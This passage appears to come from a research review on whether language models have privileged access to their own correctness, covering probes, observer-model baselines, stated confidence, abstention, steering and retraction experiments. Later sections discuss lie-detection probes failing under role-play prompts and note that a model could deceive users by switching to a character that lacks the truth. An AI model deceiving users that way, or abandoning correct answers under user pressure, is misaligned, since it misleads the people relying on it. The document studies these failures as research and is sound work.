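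A correctness probe is therefore most likely to miss misconceptions that the model holds confidently. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and recalls it as it recalls real capitals, the probe will probably give "Sydney" a high score. That score would be wrong about the answer but might correctly reflect that the model is recalling something. A low score suggests that the model is guessing and gives no reason to suspect it of lying.

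However, *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes on eleven models distinguished correct answers from common misconceptions in TruthfulQA with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. In the four models for which it compared methods, the probability that the model called an answer true gave AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.64. If the models share these misconceptions, their activations still contain information about the error.

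But TruthfulQA collects misconceptions common among people, and a model may recognise them as false. The model in this experiment also read supplied answers instead of writing its own. Cho and colleagues rule out length and exact wording as explanations, but probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored 0.39 to 0.66 on three collections of ordinary questions and claims. Training on several collections raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 in models trained to follow instructions, but again on ordinary material. The experiment by Cheang and colleagues comes closer to testing the model's own misconceptions, because the model produced the wrong answers itself, and the best detector there reached 0.69.

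## Tests that compare a model's own activations with another model's

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may only be detecting how hard the question is. To be evidence of self-knowledge, it has to predict more accurately than an observer given the same question but not the model's activations.

Philosophers call this kind of advantage privileged access, a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people lack. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give the example of hunger. You know that you are hungry without observing yourself, while others must infer it from your face or from what you say. The paper treats a language model's access to information as privileged if the model has that access because its internal states encode the information, and if an observer who sees only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably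 recover it.

An observer can recover more about a system's internal states with more effort. So *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection as a process that gives information about those states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer.

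Ashuach and colleagues measure this advantage for probes that predict a target model's correctness:

gap = AUROC from the target's own activations − best AUROC from another model's activations

Another model's activations are a strong baseline because that model has processed the same question and may encode knowledge of the subject. If a small classifier performs better on the target's activations, this suggests that they contain information the other models' activations lack, or at least information that such a classifier cannot extract from them.

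### No general advantage across all questions

Ashuach and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on five sets of questions. TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA test factual recall, MATH has competition problems and GSM1K has school word problems. They read activations at the last token of the question in every fifth layer and averaged the AUROCs over layers. One of the observers they tried was an embedding model, which turns text into vectors but doesn't answer questions.

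On the full test sets, the models' own activations gave no general advantage. Both kinds of observer matched them in mathematics, and on factual questions only Gemma's own activations did better than the other models'. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' success, so its advantage could come from better representations of the questions rather than self-knowledge.

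Either the models have no private information about their own success, or they succeed and fail together so often that the comparison hides it.

### Questions on which the models disagree

To separate these explanations, Ashuach and colleagues also scored the probes on just the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table gives the gaps from a version of the experiment that added a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, as both target and observer. Each range covers the three factual datasets.

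| Target model | Factual, all questions | Factual, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 to +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.018 to +0.032 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.015 to +0.016 | −0.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.014 to −0.006 | 0.000 to +0.022 | −0.009 |

Without the larger model, all nine factual gaps were statistically significant. With it, seven of the nine for the smaller models remained so.

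Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5 per cent. This is a share of the distance between the best observer's score and a perfect score:

share = gap / (1 − best AUROC from another model)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap of 0.034 is 6.8 per cent of the distance between the observer's AUROC and a perfect score of 1, which implies that the observer's AUROC was about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. The same calculation for all nine factual comparisons gives about 0.48 to 0.56 for the observers and 0.50 to 0.57 for the targets. The advantage is consistent but small, and neither probe is much use for predicting which of two models will be right.

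The gap was near zero in early layers, became reliably positive between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. At the best layer, the gap ranged from 0.030 to 0.081 for the three smaller models. This fits Cheang and colleagues' account of recall, in which the middle layers carry information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt.

Ashuach and colleagues also reduced each question to a list of its names and nouns, preceded by "This text discusses", and fitted new probes on the target's activations. On factual questions, the new probes kept between 54 and 75 per cent of the original probes' above-chance performance, so a large part of the signal comes from which people and things a question mentions. An observer model can read those names too, but it may have learned more or less about them than the target has.

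### Whether the selection creates the advantage

Testing only on disagreements handicaps the observer's probe if it has learned to read the observer's own success. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions with these results:

| | Observer right | Observer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target right | 400 | 100 |
| Target wrong | 100 | 400 |

Suppose that the probe on the observer's activations detects only whether the observer will be right. Its AUROC for the target's success is 0.80 on all 1,000 questions, because the models usually agree. On the 200 disagreements its AUROC is 0, because the target is right exactly when the observer is wrong. A probe on the target's activations could therefore have a higher AUROC on these questions even if its scores were random.

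Fitting new probes on the disagreements would instead favor the observer. Its probe could learn to predict the target's successes from the observer's failures, which would give it an AUROC of 1 in this example. Ashuach and colleagues kept the original probes to prevent this, so the handicap remains.

In an appendix, they consider a related objection. Models tend to disagree on harder questions, and a change in difficulty might alter the activations in ways that happen to help the target's probe. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt both probes about equally, but the observers' probes got much worse while the targets' probes kept an advantage. This reasonably answers the objection about difficulty but not the one about selection, because selection should also hurt the observer's probe more.

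On factual questions, the observers' probes scored close to 0.5 or above it on the disagreements. They would have scored well below 0.5 if they had mainly been tracking their own models' success. But an observer's probe could have scored higher if it hadn't tracked its own model's success at all, so the size of the gap remains uncertain. For Gemma on HotpotQA and Llama on TriviaQA, the target's own probe was also barely above chance, so those two gaps are weak evidence that the target has information about itself.

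The null result in mathematics shows that selecting disagreements doesn't automatically favour the target. On GSM1K the observers did better than the targets' own probes. At the best layer, they beat the probes of the three smaller models by 0.090 to 0.145, although each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions. The corresponding shares imply observer AUROCs of about 0.61 to 0.68, so the observers' activations contained information about which problems the target would solve, even where the observer model itself got the opposite result. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any capable model can represent.

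However, the handicap may also be weak in mathematics. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens of working before answering, compared with 32 tokens for factual questions. At the end of a mathematics question, an observer's activations may therefore contain little about whether its own model will succeed, and so little that could mislead its probe. We would expect the null result whether the factual gap comes from real self-knowledge or from the handicap.

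But the handicap can arise only if an observer's activations contain information about that model's own success, which then misleads the probe. All three models served as both targets and observers, so even if the handicap caused the whole factual gap, at least some of them would probably have information about their own recall. The experiment leaves uncertain how much each model has.

A fairer observer would be a third model that was equally accurate on the questions the target got right and the ones the target got wrong. Its probe then couldn't use the observer's own correctness to predict the target's. The embedding model would also work, since it doesn't produce answers.

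### Correctness predictors shared across models

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that predicting correctness is a general skill that depends little on self-knowledge. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6 per cent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 per cent.

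These two figures are less informative than they look, because Llama answered 78.3 per cent of MMLU questions correctly and a predictor that always predicted "right" would have done about as well as either model. The comparison also used all the questions, where agreement between the models can hide private information. When the predictors were also given the answer, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, which helps it to check answers.

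They then trained Qwen 3 8B on graded answers from eight models, each labelled with the name of the model that wrote it, and called the result a generalised correctness model. It predicted Gemma 3 27B's success with an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.811 for a predictor trained only on Gemma's answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.890 and 0.857. Training on other models' graded answers therefore helped to predict a model's success, although the predictor transferred less well to new datasets than to new models.

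This is good evidence that much of what predicts correctness is common to many models. It is weaker evidence about private information, because the shared predictor and the single-model predictors were all versions of Qwen 3 8B that read the question and answer as text. None of them used the activations of Gemma or Llama, so the experiment could not test whether those activations would have improved the predictions.

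An observer's strength also matters when it reads only text. In Kirin's experiment on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning, a simple word classifier had an AUROC of 0.641, well below the probe's 0.758. A fine-tuned language model did better than the classifier on the same text. Kirin concluded that the activations did not beat every text reader across questions, although the comparison with the simple classifier alone would have suggested privileged access.

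### Asking models about themselves

Researchers have also tested for privileged access by asking models to describe themselves. Earlier work had found that a model could sometimes infer its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, from a sentence it had just written. Song and colleagues repeated the test on four models from OpenAI and Google, asking them for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and creatures from a video game.

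The models almost always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, they did no better than chance, and they judged their own sentences no better than another model's. These results undermine the earlier evidence for introspection, but they are weak evidence about correctness. Temperature changes the output scores after the network computes them, so the activations need not contain a record of it, but whether a model has recalled a fact depends on computation inside the network.

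Other experiments ask a model to predict its own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and it did this better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection to this kind of result, which is that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself.

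In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that a model explained its own activations better than some other models did, but about as well as a closely related one. They trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate particular directions inside Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions scored 76 and those of Qwen 3 8B scored 70. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, or 74 when the researchers first aligned its activations with those of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3 8B, an older and closely related model, scored 77.

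Experiments published in 2026 have given conflicting results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. A second model then predicted what the first would decide in a similar case, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removed.

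For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9 per cent of the errors, while explanations from other families' models that had given the same answer removed 31.7 per cent. Across five families, the advantage of a model's own explanations ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Some of it may come from written reasoning that only the model itself had seen, but the Gemma 3 models, which do no such reasoning, still had an advantage of 1.7 points. Since the substitute explanations always came from another family, a closely related model might have done just as well, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

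In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found an effect that is harder to attribute to imitation. They trained a model to say whether removing part of a prompt, such as a hint, would change its answer. The training labels described how the model had behaved before training, but its behaviour changed somewhat during training. When the old labels and the new behaviour conflicted, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79, 82 and 63 per cent of the time on three tasks. This happened only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original.

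Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no such advantage on more varied behaviour. One question was whether renaming a computer function's parameters would stop a model from misdescribing what the function does. They trained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 24,000 examples of each model's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model itself did. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be a fragile effect, or that models must learn the general pattern of a target's behaviour before private information can help.

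Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their behaviour. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35, although this method has an advantage because averaging removes noise. A fairer comparison scored each model's predictions against every model's behaviour, and found a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the others.

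Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible explanation for the conflict. A model computes its response to a prompt when it reads that prompt, so its activations can contain information about the response. How often the model gives way across hundreds of prompts is a fact about the whole model, and its activations in any single run need not represent it. This explanation could reconcile their result with that of Guo and colleagues, but not with that of Karvonen and colleagues, who also asked about particular prompts.

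### Information in activations and information in reports

Ashuach and colleagues only probed activations, whereas Blandfort and Pawar tested self-prediction only by asking questions. A model's activations could therefore carry private information about its recall even if the model describes itself no better than an outsider would. The model may have no mechanism for putting the signal that the probe reads into words.

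A model's accurate report about its activations does not prove that it has private information about them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which models learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the vectors for the input words did as well as the models. When the labels came from a probe trained on randomly shuffled categories, so that they no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. The models had probably been classifying the text, which an outsider could also do.

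Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in the strong sense, which requires a model to represent its internal states as such. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever they exceed a certain size. The rule's reports could be reliable and depend on internal information, but it would not be monitoring anything in the sense that "introspection" suggests.

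A model's activations can contain information that the model cannot control. Aoki and colleagues asked four models to repeat a fixed sentence 50 times and to maximise a score, without telling them that the score came from a probe on their activations. Since the words could not change, the models could raise the score only by changing their internal states. Some models showed small effects in some settings, but none did so reliably across the three datasets.

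A direct test of whether models can report private information about their correctness would again use the questions on which two models disagree. Each model would state how likely it was to be right, and another model would estimate the same probability from the question alone. If the model's own estimate was better than both the other model's and chance, it would be reporting something about itself that the other model lacked.

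## Tests of whether a model reports and acts on the confidence a probe reads

A model's activations may contain a sign that an answer is wrong even when the model states high confidence in it. To test whether the model uses what a probe reads, researchers compare the probe's output with the model's reports and choices. They also alter the activations and check whether the reports and choices change.

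### Four measures of confidence in one answer

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. A researcher can measure its confidence in that answer in at least four ways:

- Stated confidence is the model's own report, such as "80 per cent" or "highly likely".
- Answer likelihood is how probable the words of the answer were according to the model's output. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, averages the logarithms of the token probabilities and converts the result back to a probability. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6.
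- P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, comes from showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is true. The measure is the probability that the model's output gives to the reply "true".
- A probe score is the output of a probe trained to predict whether answers are correct.

If all four measures reflected one internal quantity, they would tend to rise and fall together. Comparing them on the same answers ensures that any disagreement comes from the measures, not the questions. A weak correlation between two measures does not by itself show that they reflect different quantities, because random noise in either one also weakens the correlation.

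Comparing what the measures predict is more informative. If two measures differ only in how much random noise they contain, the less noisy one should be better at predicting everything, including whether the answer is correct and whether the model later withholds it. If one measure is worse at predicting correctness but better at predicting behaviour, or if one event raises one measure and lowers the other, a single quantity cannot easily explain the results.

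*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared stated confidence with probes in five open models. After the models had answered, the probes predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs 0.10 higher on factual questions, 0.07 higher on mathematics and 0.15 higher on logic. The probes had an advantage because Kale trained them on graded answers to similar questions but gave the models no such training in stating confidence. The gap shows that the activations contain information missing from the stated confidence, but not that the models could have reported it.

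### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied how information about accuracy and stated confidence is arranged inside a model. For accuracy, they prompted the model only to solve each problem and fitted a probe to predict the share of 50 sampled attempts that were right. For stated confidence, they prompted the model to rate its confidence without solving the problem and fitted a second probe to predict that rating. In Qwen2.5 7B, R², the share of the variation in the label that a probe's predictions account for, reached 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence.

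They then compared the two probes' weight vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would usually be about this close to a right angle.

Probes at right angles can still give matching scores. Suppose each activation consisted of two numbers that were always equal, as in (1, 1) and (3, 3). A probe that read only the first number would be at right angles to one that read only the second, yet they would always agree. The two actual probes also came from different prompts, which could have made their directions differ.

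Miao and Ungar therefore ran further checks on matched activations. They found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence, and removed each set in turn. The confidence probe kept 96 to 99 per cent of its R² without the accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96 per cent without the confidence directions. The strongest correlation between combinations of the leading directions was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers and peaked at 0.40. The two quantities thus appear to be weakly related.

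They conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but fails to use it. But their accuracy label is an average over 50 attempts at the same question, so the model may only be failing to report how hard the question is.

In a third prompt, Miao and Ungar asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. For this comparison, they computed each direction by subtracting averages, as in steering. The cosine similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They call this reversal "reasoning contamination". But the prompt asked for the rating first, and they say they read activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the instruction to solve the problem could have caused the reversal but written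 reasoning could not.

They also used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each question, then steered the model towards stating that figure. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured in groups of similar predictions, fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral 7B. This is a useful way to improve calibration, but it doesn't show that the model can use the accuracy signal on its own, because the researchers supplied the probe's estimate through steering.

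### How a model produces its stated confidence

A model might compute its confidence only when asked, or it might compute it while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a question and its own answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence. The activation at the line break cannot reflect the request, because the request comes after it.

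Steering at the line break nevertheless changed the model's stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. The researchers also copied the line-break activation from a question where the model had stated low confidence into one where it had stated high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying between two high-confidence questions had much less effect.

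They then blocked attention between particular tokens. Preventing the last token from attending to the question and answer changed about 10 per cent of the ratings, no more than blocking an unimportant token did. Preventing it from attending to the line break changed about 21 per cent. That result came from a shortened prompt. The same block had no effect in the full prompt, perhaps because the information could take other routes through the longer instructions. Together, the experiments are good evidence that the model assesses its answer just after giving it and later uses that assessment to produce the rating.

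This assessment reflects more than the answer's likelihood. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38 per cent. But stated confidence was no better at predicting correctness than the answer's average log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

Probes could also read confidence at tokens where steering had no effect, so the model may not use the information there.

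### Choosing not to answer

Confidence should affect what a model does as well as what it reports. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In the first phase, each model had to choose an answer. The researchers rescaled the output probabilities to match accuracy on a separate set of questions, then recorded the probability of the chosen option. They also showed the model its answer and asked how confident it was. In the second phase, they added a fifth option, meant for questions without a clearly correct answer.

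They modelled the chance that a model would abstain by choosing the fifth option as

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

where σ converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1, and the β values are fitted to the model's choices. Difficulty was based on how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options in different orders. Because the confidence figures came from the first phase, the option to abstain could not have influenced them.

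GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 63.7 to 69.1 per cent. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Question difficulty added little to the prediction of abstention once confidence was included. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. Two models with the same confidence may therefore act differently because their thresholds differ.

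The table compares how well output probability and stated confidence predicted correctness and abstention. The abstention figures are pseudo-R², a measure of how well an equation fits yes-or-no choices. The equations for both predictors include the same control variables.

| Model | Correctness AUROC, output probability | Correctness AUROC, stated confidence | Abstention fit, output probability | Abstention fit, stated confidence |
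|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.143 | 0.175 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.153 | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.191 | 0.147 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.121 | 0.125 |

In every model, using both measures predicted abstention better than using either alone. The researchers take this as evidence of two partly separate signals, but two noisy measures of one quantity would also predict better together, because their errors would partly cancel. In Gemma and Qwen, stated confidence was worse than output probability at predicting correctness but slightly better at predicting abstention, which is harder to explain with one quantity. A general tendency towards caution that affected both the ratings and the choices could produce this pattern, but that tendency would itself be a second quantity.

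*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports the same contrast and extends it to reasoning models. A model's stated confidence was a substantially better predictor of whether it would later commit to its answer than of whether the answer was right. Activations just after the answer also predicted whether the model would commit, even though it had not yet seen the prompt offering the option to abstain.

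Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also tested whether Gemma's choices drew on information about correctness that neither confidence measure captured. They trained a probe to predict correctness from activations just before the answer, then isolated the part of its score that the two measures did not explain. That part predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, about chance level. They conclude that the model acts on its confidence rather than on privileged access to whether it is right.

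This is weaker evidence than it seems. The correctness probe's AUROC was only 0.59, so its score contained little information about correctness, and the model could still use information that a linear probe misses.

After the researchers controlled for both confidence measures, the same activations still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. Also controlling for difficulty, subject matter and other properties of the question lowered this only to 0.75. The researchers don't know what this remaining signal is. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, so the model may sometimes have chosen the fifth option because all four answers looked wrong, rather than because it was unsure which one was right.

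In a further phase, the researchers told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, but the models did not follow the instruction exactly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80 per cent, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46 per cent.

### What steering establishes

These comparisons do not show whether confidence causes a model to answer or only accompanies the actual cause. To test this, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues steered Gemma using the difference in average activations between two sets of 25 questions, all of which it had answered correctly. The model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining on one set, and only weakly preferred it on the other. Across the middle layers, steering towards the weak-preference set made the model abstain on 66.5 per cent of new questions. Steering the other way reduced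 this to 7.0 per cent.

The direction clearly affects abstention, but it is less clear that it represents confidence. The researchers chose the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The model abstains whenever that gap is negative, so the direction may represent a leaning towards the fifth option. The researchers attribute 67 per cent of the steering effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to answering, but they measured that shift as a change in the same gap, so this figure is partly a restatement of the result.

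A short calculation shows why steering experiments often have this problem. Adding a vector v to an activation h with strength α changes the score of any probe with weights w by

w·(h + αv) − w·h = α(w·v)

Steering along v also changes every other feature whose direction w is not at right angles to v. Suppose the direction for confidence is (1, 0) and the direction for caution is (−0.6, 0.8). Adding (2, 0) raises confidence by 2 and lowers caution by 1.2. If abstention depended only on caution, the model would abstain less often, and the rise in confidence would appear to be the cause.

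Miao and Ungar had a similar problem. When they steered the model's stated confidence while it was also working out the answer, its accuracy fell, so the steering changed more than the report. They had computed the steering direction by adding different notes to the same questions, some telling the model to be very cautious and others telling it to trust its reasoning. Using the same questions rules out differences in difficulty, but the direction may partly represent which note the model had read.

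Researchers can rule out an alternative explanation by removing the corresponding direction from the steering vector. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* ruled out answer likelihood this way, using a direction for stated confidence that was orthogonal to the direction for output probability. Steering Gemma 4 along it still changed how often the model abstained. This is better evidence that whatever produces stated confidence also affects whether the model abstains, because the direction came from the model's confidence ratings rather than its preference for abstaining. However, a feature such as caution could still affect both.

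Steering with a large vector may also produce activations that never occur naturally. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues avoided this problem by copying activations between questions. But a copied activation contains all its features, so this method shows that something at that position affects the output without identifying which feature is responsible.

### Taking back an answer

A model can also act on doubt by retracting an answer it has just given. The three models Yang and Jia studied rarely did so without being asked, even for wrong answers they contradicted in separate conversations. The highest retraction rate was 26 per cent, for Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as naming a politician born in New York City.

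The correctness probes predicted whether the models would retract an answer, although the probes' training data contained no examples of retraction. Steering towards "incorrect" along a direction computed from the same data, at the answer's last token only, made the models retract most of their answers. Steering the other way, towards "correct", almost eliminated retractions.

Steering towards "incorrect" worked partly by making the model keep writing. Without steering, Llama stopped immediately after 74 per cent of its answers to the questions about people's birthplaces and professions. With steering, it stopped after 0.2 per cent and often went on to give details that could expose the mistake. To test whether this explained the whole effect, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after each answer to force the model to continue. Steering still raised the share of wrong answers that Llama retracted,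 from 57 to 97 per cent.

The steered model also retracted correct answers. Only about half of the answers it retracted were wrong, roughly the same share as if it had retracted every answer. This shows that steering made the model treat its answers as wrong, rather than helping it express knowledge it already had. The result is still consistent with the claim that the direction represents belief, since a model that came to believe a correct answer was wrong should retract it.

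Steering along the probe's direction changed what the model wrote next, so the direction partly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. This makes it a better candidate for belief than a direction researchers have only shown to be readable. The direction also worked after Yang and Jia trained Llama to retract its errors. That training raised Llama's retraction rate for wrong answers from 26 to 85 per cent, and the original probe became better at predicting correctness.

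The standard also requires the model to use the representation as a belief. A direction for "this text needs correcting" would produce the same retractions. To tell this apart from a belief, a researcher could steer the model to reject "Hillary Clinton" as a politician born in New York City, then ask whether she could have attended primary school there without her family moving. Steering should affect the answer if it changed the model's belief about her birthplace, but not if it only made the model more likely to correct the previous sentence.

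When Llama made a mistake partway through a mathematics problem, steering it towards "incorrect" at that point led it to the right final answer in 20 per cent of cases. In those cases, the model must have done further work after rejecting the step, but a tendency to make corrections could also explain this.

The evidence suggests that the model assesses its answer while giving it and uses that assessment to decide whether to retract. It does not yet show that the model has a stable view of the facts that it would apply in other contexts.

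### When the user replies

Most of these experiments measure confidence around a single answer. Tran tracked four measures of confidence into a second turn of conversation, using 200 trivia questions and Qwen2.5 7B. In the second turn, the user asked for the answer again, agreed with it, or disputed it and suggested a right or wrong replacement. Tran trained a probe to predict correctness from activations on the model's first answers, then used it unchanged in the second turn.

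The model corrected none of its 81 wrong answers when asked again, but corrected 65 when given the right answer. The table gives the average change in each measure after two kinds of reply, and each measure's AUROC for correctness before and after the user proposed a wrong answer.

| Measure | Change when asked again | Change when user proposes a wrong answer | AUROC before wrong suggestion | AUROC after |
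|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Answer likelihood | +0.14 | +0.02 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | −0.26 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Probe score | +0.15 | −0.03 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Before the user replied, likelihood, P(True) and the probe were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. After the user suggested a wrong answer, only P(True) ranked them as accurately as before. Asking again raised likelihood and lowered stated confidence, even though it corrected no errors. Likelihood may have risen because an answer is easy to repeat once it appears in the conversation.

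On the 81 answers that stayed wrong after the user asked again, the probe score rose by an average of 0.38. It also rose when the model switched to the right answer, and it fell when the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Tran suggests that in this model the probe followed the answer the model kept, whether or not it was true.

The 0.38 comes from questions that Tran also used to fit the probe. On those questions, the probe classified every first answer correctly, with scores very close to 0 or 1. Wrong answers therefore started near 0, and almost any change in the activations would raise their scores. This helps explain why the rise appeared in all 24 combinations of model and dataset that Tran tested.

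Tran then repeated the analysis with probes trained without the test questions. The result did not hold for four of the six models. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe score still rose by 0.32 on answers that stayed wrong, and in Llama 3 8B it rose by 0.20 when the user asked again and by 0.12 when the user agreed. In Qwen2 7B, the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. In Mistral 7B and Phi-4, the scores fell. In Qwen2.5 14B, they fell when the user asked again but rose when the user agreed. The evidence that correctness probes track the answer a model keeps therefore comes from one model, with some support from a second.

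The measures disagreed more generally, though in different ways. In the four models without a reliable rise, asking again usually increased answer likelihood and barely changed P(True), while the average probe score fell in three of them. These comparisons were exploratory. Before running the experiment, Tran predicted that a wrong suggestion would raise stated confidence, but stated confidence fell. Tran did no steering, so the experiment shows which measures change together but not whether any of them affects the answer.

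Tran also gave Qwen2.5 7B the option to abstain after it had repeated its answer. The model abstained on 94 per cent of the answers that had stayed wrong, but also on 62 per cent of those that had stayed right.

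## Tests that change the role a model plays

An instruction to play a character can change a model's answers to hundreds of questions at once, even if it mentions none of them, whereas a user who disputes an answer may change what the model says about one question. A chatbot told only that it is "a staunch flat-earther" will deny that the Earth is round.

A model playing a flat-earther may still treat the Earth as round and deny it because the character would, or it may treat the Earth as flat for as long as it plays the character. The character's belief that the Earth is flat differs from the model's default belief. In ordinary use the two beliefs are the same, so a probe trained on ordinary conversations could be tracking either.

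Whether the denial is a lie depends on whose belief counts. Von Klinski and colleagues use the model's default belief, which makes it a lie. If beliefs belong to the characters a model plays, the flat-earther is sincere. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) points out an awkward consequence of this second view, which is that a model could deceive a user without any character lying, by switching to a character that doesn't know the answer.

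### Fifteen characters who deny the facts

Von Klinski and colleagues tested which of the two beliefs existing probes follow. They prompted models to play fifteen characters: five from the real world (such as an astrologer), five from fiction (such as a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation) and five from history (such as a medieval physician). The prompts described the characters without giving their views on the test questions. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions, such as "Was the 1969 Moon landing staged on a film set?", once as a helpful assistant and once in character. This gave 8,916 responses, with the assistant always right and the character always wrong.

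The researchers then applied eight earlier probing methods, one of them in two versions. On Llama, most had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 for separating the true answers from the false ones. But every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a character prompt, so a probe that detected only role-play would have had an AUROC of 1.

To remove this clue, they placed both answers under the same character prompt. The model had written the true answer as an assistant, and they inserted it as if the flat-earther had said it. Several probes then fell below chance. Inserting text that the model did not write in that context might confuse a probe, so they also placed both answers under the assistant prompt. The average AUROC across all the probes was 0.80 under the assistant prompt and 0.68 under the character prompts, so the character prompt caused much of the failure.

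### Likelihood, character belief and compliance

Under a character prompt, the true answer is improbable, contradicts the character and disobeys the prompt. A probe that tracked any of these properties could rank the answers backwards. Von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each one:

- In the likelihood test, the model reads a quiz that awards points for false answers, with most earlier questions answered falsely. The false answer to the next question is then always more probable than the true one.
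- In the character-belief test, the prompt says that Nora privately takes 7 × 6 to be 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
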